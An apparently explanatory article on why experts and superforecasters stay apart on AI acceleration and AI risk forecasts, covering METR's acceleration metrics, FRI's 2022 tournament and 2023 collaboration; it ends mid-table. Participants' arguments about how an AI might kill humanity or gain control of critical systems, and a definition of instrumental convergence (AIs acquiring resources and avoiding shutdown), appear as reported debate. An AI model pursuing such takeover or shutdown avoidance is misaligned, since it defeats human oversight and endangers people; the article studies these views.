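# Why forecasters still disagree about AI acceleration after discussing it

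## The dispute, the forecasters and how agreement is measured

AI acceleration means that AI progress, or the economic growth it drives, becomes markedly faster than its recent trend. Skilled forecasters and AI specialists disagree about how likely this is, how large it would be and how it would affect the world. Since 2022, researchers have several times asked people from both groups for their probabilities, had them argue or consider new evidence, and then asked again. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran or helped to run these exercises. The groups' median forecasts changed little after participants argued, but somewhat more after real-world events.

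### What the dispute is about

One claim is that AI progress could feed on itself. If AI systems come to do most of what human AI researchers do, each generation of systems could help build the next one sooner. Forecasting this requires a numerical threshold, so METR, an organization that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, worked with FRI on a definition based on a threefold speed-up. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) measures progress in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration occurs if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the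 start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

The tripling applies to the speed of progress, so it triples the exponent. In a hypothetical case where effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, a threefold acceleration would make it grow a thousandfold a year, not thirtyfold, because it would grow tenfold every four months.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a lower bar. Its policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on internal company data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) gives the main figures in *AI Is Speeding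 Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is now a large part of the dispute.

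The other claim is about the economy. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect the US economy to grow by about 2% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. FRI's 2023 study defined transformative growth as world GDP growing by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. An economy that grew by 15% every year would double in five years.

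Economists' views span most of the range between those figures. Karger and colleagues sort their research into three schools, according to how much human labor each thinks AI can replace. Daron Acemoglu, at the skeptical end, estimates that realistic near-term adoption adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital), because most of the tasks exposed to AI are low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, a gain they expect to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. At the optimistic end, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which AI automates both production and research, so that capital and ideas reinforce each other and the growth rate itself keeps rising. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even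 odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly substitute for human labor arrives, but they acknowledge that regulatory, physical and alignment constraints make the forecast very uncertain.

A person can accept the claim about research and reject the one about growth, because laboratories may produce remarkable systems that hospitals, builders and ministries take decades to adopt. Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was used, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could limit its use.

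### Who the forecasters are

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. To qualify for METR's 2025 survey, a person must have finished in the top 2% in one of the four years of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, or been highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The case for listening to superforecasters is that they have repeatedly made accurate forecasts on questions that were later resolved, and few AI specialists have a comparable record.

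Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, however, that most evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years; in one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite work by Tetlock's team in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation from base rates on at least some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. Nobody yet knows how much of superforecasters' skill carries over to questions about 2050 or 2100.

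Domain experts know how the systems work and where the research is heading, and they may notice early that a historical base rate has stopped applying. But people who expect a technology to be momentous are more likely to build a career on it, so some experts' optimism or alarm may predate their expertise.

Studies also differ in whom they count as experts, so a ten-point gap between experts and superforecasters in one study doesn't mean the same thing as a ten-point gap in another. The 89 experts in FRI's 2022 tournament included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who studied existential risk at think tanks. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of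 effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. In the 2023 study, the group worried about AI consisted of people recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in that movement. METR's eight experts in 2025 had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and one had a doctorate in computer science. FRI's current panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

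The labels also don't match people's opinions exactly. Two of the eleven skeptics in 2023 were domain experts, and several people on the worried side had strong public records in short-range forecasting.

### The four exercises

- From June to October 2022 FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of deliberation with incentives both for accuracy and for rationales that improved other people's forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes.
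- In April and May 2023 FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a structured exchange in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would settle the dispute, between 11 "skeptics" with low forecasts of AI existential risk and 11 "concerned" participants with high ones.
- In 2025 METR and FRI carried out a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters on the chance of a threefold acceleration, and on its consequences, under several hypothetical test results.
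- Since mid-2025 FRI has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated waves of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which in April and May 2026 repeated an earlier question for the first time, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports.

These exercises tested different ways of influencing forecasters' beliefs. In 2022 and 2023, participants exchanged arguments, and FRI could see whether arguments alone would change their minds. In the 2025 pilot, people said what they would think if AI passed a certain test. Between the LEAP waves, nobody had to answer an opponent, but nine months passed, during which new models and results came out. These influences overlapped in 2023, when participants also answered dozens of hypothetical questions, during two unusually eventful months for AI.

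The subject of the dispute also changed. In 2022 and 2023, forecasters mainly disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or a collapse of civilization by 2100, which is a separate question from growth or the speed of research. People can agree on one and not the other. The 2023 skeptics and their opponents both put the chance of AI surpassing humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 at around 90%, but they remained far apart on the chance of catastrophe. Much of the evidence comparing forecasts before and after discussion is therefore about risk, and it applies less directly to acceleration.

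### What counts as convergence

Two groups have converged if the distance between their forecasts, measured on a stated scale, is smaller at the end of the study than at the start. The distance is *D* = |*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)|, where *a* and *b* are the groups' median probabilities and *f* is the scale, such as plain percentages or log odds. Discussions of these studies also use "agreement" to mean several other things.

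Movement is a change in a person's or group's own forecast, and it doesn't necessarily bring forecasters closer together. If experts and superforecasters both raise their estimates by five points after a striking result, the gap between them stays the same. A group's median can also stay the same even when five of its eleven members raise their forecasts and five lower theirs.

Disagreement can also narrow within a group, and AI experts have plenty of it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the total variation in LEAP experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts, and found that each made up roughly half. Experts could resolve many of those differences and still be no closer to the superforecasters. A group whose members talk mainly to each other may even converge on a position further from the other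 group's.

Forecasters can also agree about what the other side thinks. A skeptic who can predict an opponent's forecast and give the opponent's three best reasons for it has understood the opponent's view without conceding anything. FRI tested for this kind of agreement in 2022 by asking participants to forecast each other's forecasts, and in 2023 by asking them to summarize each other's arguments.

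Finally, people can agree on a conditional forecast, which is the probability someone gives to one event supposing that another has happened. In the 2025 pilot, the experts' and superforecasters' medians for a threefold acceleration came within 2.5 points of each other once participants supposed that AI systems outdid human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The two groups could still differ about how likely that supposition is. Conditional agreement becomes ordinary agreement only if the event happens, both sides accept that it happened, and both revise their forecasts as they said they would. The last condition may not hold, because people are not always good at predicting how they will change their minds.

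### The same shift on three scales

In an invented example, one side gives an event a 40% chance before a discussion and the other gives it 2%. Afterwards the figures are 30% and 3%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 40% chance is odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The odds ratio between the two sides is one side's odds divided by the other's. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the gap in log odds is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio.

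| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High side, probability | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Low side, probability | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| Gap in percentage points | 38 | 27 | −11 |
| High side, odds | 0.667 | 0.429 | divided by 1.56 |
| Low side, odds | 0.0204 | 0.0309 | multiplied by 1.52 |
| Odds ratio between the sides | 32.7 | 13.9 | divided by 2.36 |
| High side, log odds | −0.41 | −0.85 | −0.44 |
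| Low side, log odds | −3.89 | −3.48 | +0.42 |
| Gap in log odds | 3.49 | 2.63 | −0.86 |

The high side moved ten percentage points and the low side one, but in log odds the two sides moved toward each other by almost the same amount. Log odds are worth considering because, by Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor, whatever the odds were to begin with. That factor is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. On this reading, the high side treated the discussion as evidence that divided the odds of the event by about 1.56, and the low side treated it as evidence that multiplied them by about 1.52.

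All the scales show convergence here, but changing one number can make them give opposite results. Suppose the low side had dropped from 2% to 1% while the high side still went from 40% to 30%. The gap in percentage points would shrink from 38 to 29, which counts as convergence. But the odds ratio would grow from 32.7 to 42.4, and the gap in log odds from 3.49 to 3.75, so on those scales the groups would have diverged.

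Both answers are valid. Percentage points suit someone deciding how much to spend on a danger, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, while log odds suit someone asking how strongly people responded to an argument. The choice of measure mattered in the 2025 pilot. METR found that both groups raised their estimates of extreme social upheaval by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold acceleration. But the superforecasters had started below half a percent, so their estimates hardly changed in percentage points.

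Log odds can exaggerate changes in tiny probabilities. The lowest forecast among the 2023 skeptics rose from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%. In log odds, that is a bigger change than going from 1% to 90%, but it's doubtful that anyone's view of the world changed that much. Forecasts this small also depend on the wording of the question. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, people gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower when asked in odds than when asked in percentages, according to the discussion under FRI's announcement. An FRI employee replied there that practiced forecasters were probably less susceptible, but FRI had not tested them. Any before-and-after comparison of small probabilities should at least use the same format both times.

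### What can pass for persuasion

When two groups do end up closer after a discussion, the discussion is only one candidate for the cause.

News, rather than discussion, could explain some of the changes in forecasts. GPT-4 had just come out when the 2023 collaboration began, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave those reactions as their reason. These three might well have lowered their forecasts without talking to a skeptic.

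Dropout can shift a group's median without anyone changing a forecast. If five experts forecast 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, their median is 20%. If the two highest leave, the median falls to 10%. Another commenter on FRI's announcement said that 51% of experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The commenter suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more ready to accept arguments for extreme risks. Nobody tested that guess, but the uneven attrition is a problem even if it is wrong. The remedy is to compare only people who answered both times, as FRI did with the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and the eighth LEAP waves.

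Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Suppose a person's settled view is around 10%, but the number they write down varies between 5% and 15% from week to week. Researchers who recruit people for high answers will catch more of them in a 15% week, and their next answers will on average be lower. If the other side is recruited for low answers, its next answers will on average be higher, so the two groups will move closer together even without any discussion. The 2023 study may have this problem because FRI chose the skeptics for forecasts below 1% in the earlier tournament. Two things reduce the risk. FRI took a fresh forecast from everyone at the start of the project, by which time some of the drift had probably already happened, and it chose the concerned participants by recommendation and expected views, not by a measured number. The problem is much worse when an analyst sorts people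 by their first answer and then measures their change from that same answer.

People also conform. Psychologists call it normative influence when someone goes along with others for social reasons, and informational influence when someone takes another person's change of mind as a sign that there is something to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues draw this distinction when discussing why participants expected their own peers to sway them. They think informational influence is more likely, but leave testing this to later work. Normative influence could make a group look persuaded when its members are only being polite. It could also keep people from changing their minds. One participant in the 2022 tournament wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

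A control group would deal with most of this. Researchers would randomly assign some forecasters to discuss the question and others only to forecast twice over the same months. News, random drift and further private thought would affect both groups, so the effect of discussion would be the difference between their changes. If the gap narrowed by 11 points among those who talked and by 8 among those who didn't, discussion would account for 3 points of the narrowing.

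Neither the 2022 tournament nor the 2023 collaboration had a control group, so nobody can tell whether argument caused the small convergence in 2023. The failures to converge are also hard to interpret. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side of the tournament materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Argument may have had no effect. Or events during those months may have been pushing the sides apart while argument held them together. In that case, a control group would have drifted further apart, and the discussion would have had a benefit that doesn't show up in the medians. Asking people why they changed their forecasts, as FRI did in 2023, is a partial substitute for a control group, but people often misjudge their own reasons, and those whose forecasts stayed the same have no change to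 explain.

Even well-established convergence would not show that anyone had become more accurate. If the best estimate on the available evidence is 2%, a skeptic who moves from 2% to 20% after a discussion has moved closer to the other side but become less accurate. Outcomes would normally show whose forecasts were better, but for existential risk they arrive too late or not at all. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this problem as slow accuracy feedback with elusive proxies for the long run. Only the short-range questions can be scored so far. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. On three AI benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY),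 both groups had expected too little progress, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If the two groups had agreed on a forecast midway between theirs on those questions in 2022, it would still have been too low.

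## Whether argument moved forecasters in the 2022 tournament

FRI hoped that the XPT would bring experts and superforecasters closer together, but it mostly didn't. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, called persuasion "largely a wash" in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The main exception was the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, where the gap between AI experts and superforecasters roughly halved in percentage points. It narrowed only because the experts lowered their forecasts. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, moving further from the experts' initial forecasts.

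### How the tournament worked

To find experts, the organizers wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts then used publications and work history to judge who was an expert and in which field, and a third settled disagreements. The organizers took more AI experts than climate experts because more of the questions were about AI. Karger calls the group a convenience sample, since it contains only people willing to spend four months on such a project.

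FRI counts 80 of the 169 participants as superforecasters and 89 as experts, but these figures are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and "AI experts" below refers only to them.

In the first stage, everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. In the second, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together. In the third, FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. In the fourth, the merged teams read other teams' forecasts and reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

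The tournament had 59 questions, and every forecaster had to answer those about existential risk plus a random selection of 45 shorter-run ones. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, recalls in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that the organizers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more.

Rewarding accuracy is straightforward when the outcome is known soon enough. FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people the best expected score when they report what they really believe. A common example is the Brier rule, which gives a forecaster a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is *q* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest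 when *p* = *q*. If the person believes the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.16 for answering 20% and 0.25 for answering a noncommittal 50%.

A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate participants, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for the later dates. Participants predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more the closer they came. Karger and his collaborators had some evidence that this works. They had 1,500 members of the public, divided into three groups, forecast short-run events. One group had no incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both did better than the group without.

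McCluskey worried that scoring people against other participants would encourage groupthink. However, FRI also asked participants for their own beliefs about the long-run questions, with no money attached, and its published results mainly use those answers. The worry applies less to these unpaid answers, but participants also had no financial incentive to give them carefully.

To reward persuasion, FRI had teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and gave the winners cash prizes. McCluskey gave the prizes little attention.

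### How far the AI forecasts moved

Karger gave Rodriguez the median forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from the first stage and the end of the tournament. The other rows in this table are derived from these medians.

| AI extinction by 2100 | First stage | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −3 points |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.12 points |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.62 | −2.88 |
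| Odds ratio between the groups | 12.7 | 8.1 | divided by 1.57 |
| Gap in log odds | 2.54 | 2.09 | −0.45 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by 52% in percentage points and by 18% in log odds. Karger, using round numbers, said the groups were about ten times apart both before and after, and that anyone who cares only about ratios should see little convergence. The unrounded medians show slightly more convergence than that. All of it came from the experts lowering their forecasts. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which offset more than a third of the experts' movement in log odds.

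Karger doesn't put much weight on this result. It is statistically significant (*p* < 0.05), but the test assumes that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts from people who have argued for months on the same team aren't. News coverage may also have reassured the experts, because AI safety was getting more attention at the time. And these figures compare only the first stage with the last, so they combine the effects of what participants heard from their own side and from the other. The gap also narrowed on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, but forecasts on the short-run questions converged very little.

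Dropout is a less likely explanation for the decline in the experts' median forecast than it first appears. About a fifth of the superforecasters left before the end, yet FRI's final AI medians cover 88 superforecasters, so they apparently include the last forecasts of people who had left. If FRI treated the experts the same way, the forecasts of those who left would have kept the median near its starting point. Karger agrees that dropout may have hidden some changes of mind, though he suspects the people who left wouldn't have changed much anyway.

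Other evidence also suggests that superforecasters grew more doubtful about AI risk during the tournament. McCluskey notes that they generally became more skeptical over the persuasion stages, while the existential risk specialists as a group showed no clear pattern. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, describes surveys in which participants divided an imaginary $50 billion among risks. Superforecasters gave AI the largest share before the tournament, but afterwards they gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. Not everyone answered the second survey, so some of that change could come from who replied. Both groups still put AI first when deciding where an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers should go.

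The most dramatic convergence was on the computing cost of the largest AI experiment, where the AI experts' median forecast fell from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the superforecasters' view. It's unclear how much this shows. Most participants could skip questions of this kind, and only two AI experts answered a neighboring question about the amount of computing power, so one or two people may have shifted the median substantially. The experts may also have moved in the wrong direction. By mid-2023, McCluskey, whose own median for 2030 was $12 billion, had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single forthcoming Anthropic model.

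These are all differences between groups, and a median can't show whether members of the same team drew closer together. On AI extinction by 2030, superforecasters started far apart, with first answers ranging from zero to 21.9%, and at least one person still answered zero in the final stage. Karger saw some people revise a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had missed. Karger and colleagues suggest that such exchanges didn't have a larger overall effect because people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought.

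### Where the groups finished

In the final forecasts below, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Final medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
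| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

The gap between the groups' forecasts was largest for 2100 when measured in percentage points, but largest for 2030 when measured as a ratio. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe before 2030 was very unlikely, so the large ratios in that column are between very small probabilities.

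Across all causes, experts in the various fields put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. For catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. But both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Karger points out that forecasters have a historical base rate for asteroid strikes but not for AI.

FRI also asked when advanced AI would arrive, and the answers depended heavily on the definition. One question used criteria from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the median superforecaster gave even odds that such a system would exist by 2060. Another asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of that happening by 2030. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI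 by 2070 under a stricter definition, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or something equally transformative.

Two tournament questions dealt with economic growth above 15% in a year, the threshold FRI later used for transformative growth. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow that fast in some year by 2070. AI experts generally thought very fast growth was more likely. FRI ran the survey only once, after the discussion had ended, so its growth figure can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

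### Agreement about the near future

The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would achieve in the next several years. The median AI expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in 2030. The median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than both forecasts. A difference in years isn't directly comparable with a difference in probabilities, but five years is a modest disagreement between groups whose estimates of the probability that AI would wipe out humanity differed about eightfold.

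FRI found the same pattern when it compared the participants most and least worried about AI, regardless of job title. The most worried group predicted that computing for the largest AI experiment in 2030 would cost $156 million, while the least worried group predicted $100 million.

Karger's explanation is that a curve that will later rise steeply can look much like a flat line at first. Two people can therefore expect similar benchmark scores in 2025 and very different worlds in 2100. This made it hard to change minds in the tournament, because participants had few forecasts about 2024 that they could use to show that the other side was wrong about 2100.

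Karger and colleagues report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They are suspicious of this pattern and connect it to the fact that nobody will soon be embarrassed by a forecast about 2100. But someone who sincerely expects AI progress to compound would also make ordinary forecasts for next year and startling ones for the end of the century, so the pattern, though consistent with bias, isn't good evidence of it.

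### What the two sides said to each other

According to Hadshar, when the teams discussed AI catastrophe, they mainly debated whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause that much harm. On timing, skeptics thought further progress might need new breakthroughs, and pointed out that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had been poor. Their opponents answered that recent progress had been faster than predicted and that larger models might keep improving.

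On the second question, skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. Millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little from the effort of reaching them, and humans would defend themselves. The other side listed possible methods, including biological and nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. They added that an AI might improve itself until it found a method, and might only need to succeed once. The teams also argued about whether people would hand over control of critical systems. Skeptics expected caution and regulation to prevent this, while their opponents expected the efficiency gains to be too tempting.

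McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Skeptics also remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey had half forgotten that intelligent people held this view, and in 2022 had little evidence against it that was easy to put into words. McCluskey did change one participant's mind on one point. The participant thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes, so McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect. The participant came to think the problem might be solvable, but probably had other objections that never came up.

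An expert who commented on McCluskey's review remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their risk estimates, partly by mentioning considerations they had missed and partly by correcting misreadings of the questions. The expert conceded that the overall change was small.

McCluskey's most surprising change of mind was about the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, a question unrelated to AI. Someone suggested that an alien invasion might count as such a cause, and the organizers confirmed that it would. McCluskey then raised the estimate from 0.01% to 2%, partly because of this clarification.

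Other exchanges stalled over what counted as evidence. Karger describes experts who took their forecasts from *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and superforecasters who replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI also appeared in the question's background material. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's number as the most extreme position a respectable person could take.

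The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though the top fifth was only five people. One possible explanation is that understanding the other side makes people less worried. A more mundane one, from Hadshar, is that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts together. They scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

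### Was it a fair test of argument?

Several participants thought the format was poor. Damien Laird, who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) results, had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted that he had ever done so in a comment thread where people reply at different times. He kept wanting to set up calls. Another participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, reported steadily losing motivation. One pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes, and teammates usually took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten most of the details. The team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant would have preferred three to five people.

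McCluskey thought the discussion was moderately productive for a couple of weeks, then went on for most of three months with little result. He found that reading other teams' summaries, which was the purpose of the fourth stage, added almost nothing. Experiences varied between teams, and at least one participant found the best discussions came late.

McCluskey's more serious complaint is that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, though he met only a small fraction of the 169. A participant on the skeptical side complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't dealt with the best critiques of their position. If both are right, we can't learn much from the tournament about how superforecasters respond to a well-informed case for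 AI risk, or how worried experts respond to a well-informed case against it.

AI experts were also outnumbered. McCluskey counts 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts answering the question on AI extinction, and guesses that this imbalance created mild peer pressure against the AI experts' position. One biology expert later admitted to having gone along with everyone else's forecasts on AI. Peer pressure could explain what happened to the medians, but so could superforecasters having better arguments, or being better at expressing them as probabilities, which McCluskey also thinks likely.

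The blogger Scott Alexander argued in July 2023 that the tournament gave people too little time on AI. He thought many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion mixed in with many other questions. His argument has some support, since someone who spent 40 hours on the tournament and divided them equally among 59 questions would have had about 40 minutes for each. One of his readers objected that the basic arguments are easy to grasp and familiar from films, and that the skeptics had understood them and found them implausible. The tournament can't show who is right, because nobody randomly assigned some participants to spend longer on AI.

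In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger accepts much of this criticism. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure, since FRI didn't require calls or have anyone step in when a discussion between two people stalled. He agrees that recruitment was somewhat ad hoc, and that the experts may have been younger and more closely tied to effective altruism than people usually imagine experts to be. He also calls dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He read many of the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, but others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

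He doesn't accept that low engagement explains away the result, because the tournament got more time and effort from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of these subjects did, and a critic can always say that people should have spent longer. That is a fair reply to a general complaint about effort, but not to Alexander's point that the effort was spread across too many subjects. FRI responded to that point with the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which dealt only with AI and added video calls.

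## Whether understanding the other side brought agreement in 2023

By the end of the 2023 collaboration, the eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants could summarize most of each other's case, but their forecasts were still far apart. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues published FRI's full account in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

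### How FRI set up the collaboration

The skeptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and their reasoning and willingness to collaborate had impressed FRI's researchers or other participants. For the concerned side, FRI began with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, then looked among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It wanted people who could explain their worries clearly and whom it expected to forecast above 10%. But three of the eleven concerned participants started at 10% or lower, and two of the skeptics started above 1%.

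The main question was about existential catastrophe, which included human extinction and any collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million.

FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Before the project began, FRI asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that the funder's staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

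Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with one person from the other side. FRI asked each pair to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts, mostly ones that could be answered by 2030. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Each participant could have about four calls in the eight weeks, so most never spoke one-on-one with most of their opponents.

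This design addresses several complaints about the XPT, including Scott Alexander's that it left too little time for AI, since 80 hours on AI alone is a serious effort. However, the skeptics had extra reading and expert sessions, and they spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group. Their small movement is therefore good evidence of how they respond to the case for AI risk, but the study is a weaker test of how concerned people respond to a thorough case against it.

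Open Philanthropy funded the work, suggested participants and reading, and supplied some of the specialists. Under the question's rules, a panel of its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This doesn't show that the funder influenced anyone's forecast, but if the people its staff recommended shared a particular version of the case for AI risk, the skeptics mostly encountered that version. People recommended as good advocates may also be less likely than most to change their minds.

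FRI deliberately left out people with views in the middle, so the group medians aren't estimates of what AI experts or superforecasters in general believe. With eleven people on each side, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so one person can change it.

### Whether each side understood the other

In a final survey, FRI asked all participants for each side's three best arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers, so readers can compare each side's own arguments with its opponents' summary of them. One argument concerned alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Another concerned instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different goals would develop similar sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down, because these help with almost any goal.

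| Argument, as its own side gave it | In the other side's grouped answers? |
|---|---|
| **Skeptics:** many things must go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AIs will want to harm many people | No |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | Yes, in similar terms |
| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | No |
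| **Concerned:** many things must go right for humanity to survive | No |
| Base rates are a poor guide to transformative technology | Yes |
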